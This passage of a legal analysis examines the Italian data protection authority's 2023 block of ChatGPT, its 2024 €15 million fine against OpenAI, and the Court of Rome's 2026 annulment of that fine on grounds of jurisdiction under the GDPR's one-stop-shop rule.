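Salvini did not explain why he found the order disproportionate, but several lawyers have argued that it was. A proportionate measure goes no further than its aim requires. Pollicino and De Gregorio point out that Stanzione did not say in the order how he had weighed other interests, such as people's freedom to use ChatGPT. They think involving the rest of the board earlier would have helped, and that an exchange with OpenAI beforehand could have avoided the block. The lawyer Etienne Wery was harsher. In *ChatGPT interdit en Italie*, written the day after Stanzione signed the order, Wery (2023) compared it to a bazooka, called it rushed and poorly reasoned, and said it overlooked the fundamental questions that AI raises under the GDPR.

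The jurist Vitalba Azzollini gave the most developed defence in a newspaper article of 5 April, *Qual è la vera posta in gioco su privacy e intelligenza artificiale*. She argued that the Garante had limited the processing of certain data and had not banned the service. OpenAI could have kept ChatGPT running in Italy if it had excluded the data of the people concerned. It apparently could not separate those data from the rest, and she considered this damning in itself. The GDPR entitles each person to have their data corrected, erased or restricted, and if OpenAI could not isolate Italian data for the Garante, it could not isolate one person's data on request.

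This argument is clever and partly correct, since OpenAI later admitted that it was still researching how to correct its models' output. But it holds only for the training data, not for the conversations, which OpenAI could not carry on without processing what Italian users typed. Scudiero had already written on 1 April that Stanzione had in effect granted the moratorium on generative AI that Elon Musk and others were calling for. Azzollini also overreached on the legal basis when she ruled out legitimate interest because ChatGPT's errors harm people. Six days later, the board offered OpenAI that option.

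Her other main reply was to those who wanted the Garante to hold back because the GDPR is poorly suited to AI. She wrote that an administrative authority must apply the law, and that it must protect people's rights before it can start a dialogue with the company.

The first half of this argument is right, and it answers the suggestion that the Garante should have ignored OpenAI until Parliament or Brussels wrote better rules. The second half doesn't follow. Article 58(2) of the GDPR offers measures including a warning, a reprimand, an order to comply by a set date, a temporary limitation and a fine. Recital 129 in the preamble adds that each measure should be "appropriate, necessary and proportionate" and that anyone it would harm should be heard first. In a 2024 case about a German savings bank, the EU's Court of Justice went further, holding that an authority that finds a breach need not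 use its corrective powers at all if doing so would not be appropriate, necessary or proportionate. Applying the GDPR therefore includes choosing among these measures and being able to justify the choice. Stanzione chose one of the most severe and gave almost no reasons for it.

A defender could still say that only a severe measure would have made OpenAI act, and there is some evidence for this. While ChatGPT was offline, the company met the board within a week and reported that it had satisfied seven conditions by the end of the month. Once the service was back, the company mishandled the information campaign and was slow to choose an age verification system. But the Garante did not try a polite letter in March, so neither it nor Pollicino and De Gregorio can show whether one would have worked as well.

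The Garante did send DeepSeek a request for information in January 2025 before ordering a stop, although it saw a "potential high risk for the data of millions of people in Italy", as quoted by Fortune (2025). Guido Scorza, then still on the board, told an interviewer that he hoped such a stop would not become standard procedure, and stressed that the Garante had asked for information first, according to Italpress. He was talking about DeepSeek, but the critics had wanted the Garante to follow the same sequence with OpenAI.

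## Did the later fine and its annulment bear out her case?

On 2 November 2024 the Garante closed its inquiry into ChatGPT by fining OpenAI €15 million and ordering it to run a six-month information campaign. The Court of Rome annulled that decision on 18 March 2026 because the case already belonged to Ireland's data protection authority when the Garante ruled. Neither decision settles much about Cerrina Feroni's argument. The board that imposed the fine had also ratified the 2023 block, so the fine isn't independent confirmation that the block was right. The court was independent, but it never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law.

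### Her part in Decision 755

The Garante's staff investigated OpenAI and notified it of the charges on 26 January 2024. OpenAI replied in writing in March and at a hearing in April. Cerrina Feroni, as rapporteur, then presented the case to Stanzione, Ghiglia and Scorza, and the four decided it together. Garante Privacy's text of Decision 755 carries her signature as rapporteur and Stanzione's as president, but it records no vote and does not show who drafted which part. She is unlikely to have signed as rapporteur if she strongly disagreed with the decision. Still, the reasoning is the board's, so none of its sentences can be quoted as hers.

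### The five violations

Apart from the information campaign, the board judged OpenAI's practices as they stood on 30 March 2023, the day of the order.

| Violation | OpenAI's defence | The board's answer | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not notify the Garante of the March 2023 data breach, which may have affected 440 users in Italy (Article 33) | It told the Irish authority within 72 hours and assumed the others would hear of it | Without an EU establishment, OpenAI had to notify the authority of each country affected | €320,000 |
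| Could not prove that it had identified a legal basis for training before it began (Articles 5(2) and 6) | The GDPR did not apply until people in the EU started using ChatGPT as a service | The GDPR applied from the launch, and OpenAI's first draft assessment came almost three months later | Part of €9 million |
| Did not properly inform users and non-users about training (Articles 5(1)(a), 12 and 13) | A pop-up warned users that trainers might review their chats, and 170 posts and papers described its research | "Improving" a service does not tell users about training, and non-users had no reason to read the papers | Part of €9 million |
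| Had no age check (Articles 24 and 25(1)) | Neither Italian law nor the GDPR requires age verification | OpenAI's own terms required a parent's permission for teenagers, and it could not tell whether they had it | Part of €9 million |
| Did not run the 2023 information campaign as instructed (Article 83(5)(e)) | It acted in good faith and had no marketing department | OpenAI had not agreed the content, and the campaign was too short to reach the public | €5.68 million |

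The board confirmed some of what Stanzione had found in 2023 and added detail. For example, OpenAI's privacy policy was available only in English, and new users could not read it before entering their data. On children, the board dropped the charge under Article 8, which concerns consent, because OpenAI relied on a contract with its users instead. It reached much the same result under Articles 24 and 25. Cerrina Feroni had called Article 25 "almost constitutional", but the board used it here only to require an age check.

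The board did not rule on inaccurate output. It considered the problem far from solved and therefore ongoing, and sent that part of the file to Ireland. Of the €15 million fine, €6 million was for the unreported breach and the failed campaign, neither of which had been a ground for the order.

The total was about 1.58% of OpenAI's 2023 worldwide turnover of roughly €948 million. The board considered the company grossly negligent for launching a worldwide service without taking minimum steps to comply. It counted as affected some 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023 and, potentially, everyone in the country with information about them on the public web. OpenAI responded that it had worked with the Garante to bring ChatGPT back within a month, and that the decision undermined Italy's ambitions in AI, according to Dataconomy's *Italy slaps OpenAI with a €15M fine over GDPR breach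 in ChatGPT* (2024). The complaint about Italy's ambitions is close to Salvini's.

### A narrower finding on training

In the order, Stanzione had found "no appropriate legal basis" for training ChatGPT on personal data. In Decision 755, the board made the narrower finding that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen a legal basis before launching ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Under Article 5(2), an organisation must be able to show that it complies with the GDPR's principles.

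OpenAI had given the Garante two assessments. One covered ChatGPT's impact on data protection, and its first draft was dated 24 February 2023. The other, which was undated, considered whether legitimate interest could justify the training. OpenAI later said it had finished the first draft of that one in February 2023 too. The company also pointed to its privacy policy of 14 March 2023, which mentioned legitimate interests in developing its services. The board found this late and unclear.

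OpenAI's main defence was that it had released ChatGPT as a free research preview and had not expected it to become a major consumer service, so its duties under the GDPR began only once people in the EU had discovered it and used it as a service. The board replied that the duties depend on whether the provider intends to offer a service, not on when the public notices it, and that a free, easy-to-use website open to the whole world showed such an intention. The board's reply is persuasive, because otherwise a company could postpone its legal duties by calling a public launch a preview.

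In its defence, OpenAI accepted that the GDPR had come to apply to ChatGPT and that it needed a legal basis for training, but it disputed the starting date and the paperwork. Ginevra Cerrina Feroni's premise that existing law already covered the technology therefore gets more support from OpenAI's pleadings than from the fine.

But the board never decided whether legitimate interest can justify training a model on text about people who have never used it. It considered this a continuing matter and left it to the Irish authority. It also treated the relevant processing as starting on launch day, although the Garante had noted in the charges that OpenAI trained the model well before then. So the order's most far-reaching finding, that the training was unlawful, did not become a final ruling even inside the Garante.

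### How the one-stop-shop ended the case

OpenAI challenged Decision 755 in the Court of Rome on ten grounds. Filing the challenge automatically suspended the campaign. On 21 March 2025 the court also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a bank or insurance guarantee for the full €15 million. A single judge, Damiana Colla, annulled the decision a year later. Her full reasons became public on 28 May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close*.

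In Tribunale di Roma (2026), Colla accepted OpenAI's first ground, that the Garante was no longer the competent authority, and did not rule on the others. When Stanzione signed the 2023 order, OpenAI had no EU establishment, so the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule (Article 56) did not yet apply and each national authority could act on its own territory under Article 55.

OpenAI incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and on 15 February 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission formally recognised it as the company's establishment in the EU. The Garante had opened the sanction proceedings 20 days before that recognition.

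The GDPR has no explicit rule for a case already under way when a company acquires an establishment. Colla therefore relied on Opinion 8/2019, in which the European Data Protection Board advised that such a case passes to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made a final decision. The opinion isn't binding legislation, but she treated it as authoritative guidance. Because the Garante did not make its final decision until November 2024, she held that it should have transferred the whole case to Ireland in February 2024.

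The Garante had anticipated this objection in a section of Decision 755. It argued that only continuing violations move to the new authority, while those that ended before the establishment existed stay with the original one. It therefore kept the five violations in the table and sent the accuracy problem to Ireland.

Colla found no legal basis for this distinction. The European Data Protection Board had written that the question "mainly" concerns continuing violations, and she took this to describe where the question usually comes up, without excluding finished violations. She added that a court has to settle competence first, and could not do so if the answer depended on analysing each violation. The Garante's approach would also split one case between several authorities, as it had here. Other national authorities investigating OpenAI had sent their files to Ireland.

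Decision 755 rather illustrates her worry about uncertainty. To keep jurisdiction over the transparency violation, the board classified it as complete on launch day and not continuing. But when the board assessed how serious the violation was, it said the violation had lasted four months, until the order. The Garante can fairly reply that the violation was over by February 2024 under either description. Still, a rule about who may decide a case should probably not depend on such flexible labels.

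Colla left the other nine grounds undecided, including whether the GDPR applied from the launch, whether OpenAI had committed each violation, and whether the fine and the campaign were proportionate. She also made each side pay its own costs, partly because the questions were new.

### What the judgment means for the 2023 order

Colla annulled only Decision 755. She mentioned the order and the conditions of 11 April 2023 as background, and OpenAI had not asked her to annul either.

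Colla's reasoning, if anything, supports the Garante's competence in March 2023. She accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened the sanction proceedings in January 2024, when the Irish authority had not yet recognised OpenAI's establishment, and the order was issued ten months before that. The board had also cited a passage of Opinion 8/2019 which says that a later change of lead authority does not retroactively remove the legal basis for what the first authority did. Colla counted from the recognition in 2024, a date OpenAI itself relied on, which answers the possible objection that OpenAI had incorporated its Irish company six days before Stanzione signed the order.

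So no Italian court struck down the ChatGPT block. Colla didn't approve it either, and the complaints that Pollicino, De Gregorio and others made about its urgency and proportionality were not before her.

### Victory, technicality or gap in the law?

The law firm WSGR, whose clients include OpenAI, presented the result as a victory in *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026). That is accurate about the outcome, since OpenAI avoided both the fine and the campaign. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* is more useful because it identifies the central issue as who was authorised to impose the penalty.

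Theodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, commented the day after the ruling, before the reasons were available. In Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), he recalled questioning the size of the fine in 2024 because it was close to Clearview's, but he thought the violations were hard to contest. He also credited the 2023 block with quick changes to ChatGPT, such as the privacy notice and the training opt-out, and wrote that none of this "would have happened on a voluntary basis". He can't know that, since the Garante had not tried a softer measure first. But his broader point is sound, because OpenAI made those changes more than a year before the fine and the annulment did not undo them.

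After the reasons were published, Christakis and the Italian data protection lawyer Giulio Monga attacked them in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026). The paper argues that Colla took the case away from Italy without showing that Ireland could take it over. An authority leads a case because the company is established in its country, and OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT. If Ireland cannot punish what OpenAI did before February 2024, and no other country may, that conduct will go unpunished.

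They use DeepSeek as an example of what could follow. About a dozen European authorities are investigating the company, which has no EU establishment. If it gained recognition for an EU establishment a month before the first fine, every pending case would fail under Colla's reasoning, and the new lead authority might be unable to punish the older conduct. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* calls this a playbook for companies from outside the EU. However, there is no evidence that OpenAI set up in Ireland for this purpose. Many American technology companies have their European base there, and OpenAI says it was already working on the subsidiary before the data breach.

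Christakis and Monga are a little unfair when they write that Colla erased the distinction between finished and continuing violations "without examining it", because she explained at some length why it should not matter. Their doubt about Ireland is harder to answer. Opinion 8/2019 provides for a pending case to continue before the new lead authority, which suggests that the European Data Protection Board expected that authority to be able to finish it. But an advisory opinion cannot create a power that the GDPR does not contain. Christakis had also pointed out that the European task force on ChatGPT, in a footnote to its May 2024 report, referred to transferring cases about infringements of a "continuing or continuous nature", which is closer to the Garante's reading than to Colla's. He and Monga suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide, which seems right.

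The judgment is awkward for Cerrina Feroni because her defence is that the Garante applies existing law, and the one-stop-shop is part of that law. The board could have avoided the problem by reaching a final decision before 15 February 2024 or by handing the case over afterwards. She had also warned in her 2023 essay against dividing the supervision of AI among several authorities, yet the decision she presented to the board divided the OpenAI case between Rome and Dublin.

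### What has happened since

Cross-Border Data Forum reported that the Garante received the judgment on 19 March 2026 and said it could not decide whether to appeal without the court's reasons. Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* lists an official notice from the Garante about the ruling. Such cases get no second hearing on the facts, and any challenge goes straight to the Court of Cassation, Italy's supreme court, as in another dispute over a Garante penalty, Corte di Cassazione (2026). In June PPC Land still described an appeal as possible, but no report that the Garante filed one has turned up. Without an appeal, Christakis and Monga's question cannot reach the EU's Court of Justice through this case.

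The position in Ireland is no clearer. The Irish authority asked OpenAI about the data breach in April 2023 and received answers two weeks later. It was later due to receive the Italian file on accuracy and legitimate interest, along with files from other countries. According to Christakis, no European authority other than the Garante had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period as of March 2026. No Irish decision has become public since, and it is not publicly known whether the Irish authority has opened a formal inquiry into the Italian material.

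Nor has any comment by Cerrina Feroni on the fine or its annulment been found.
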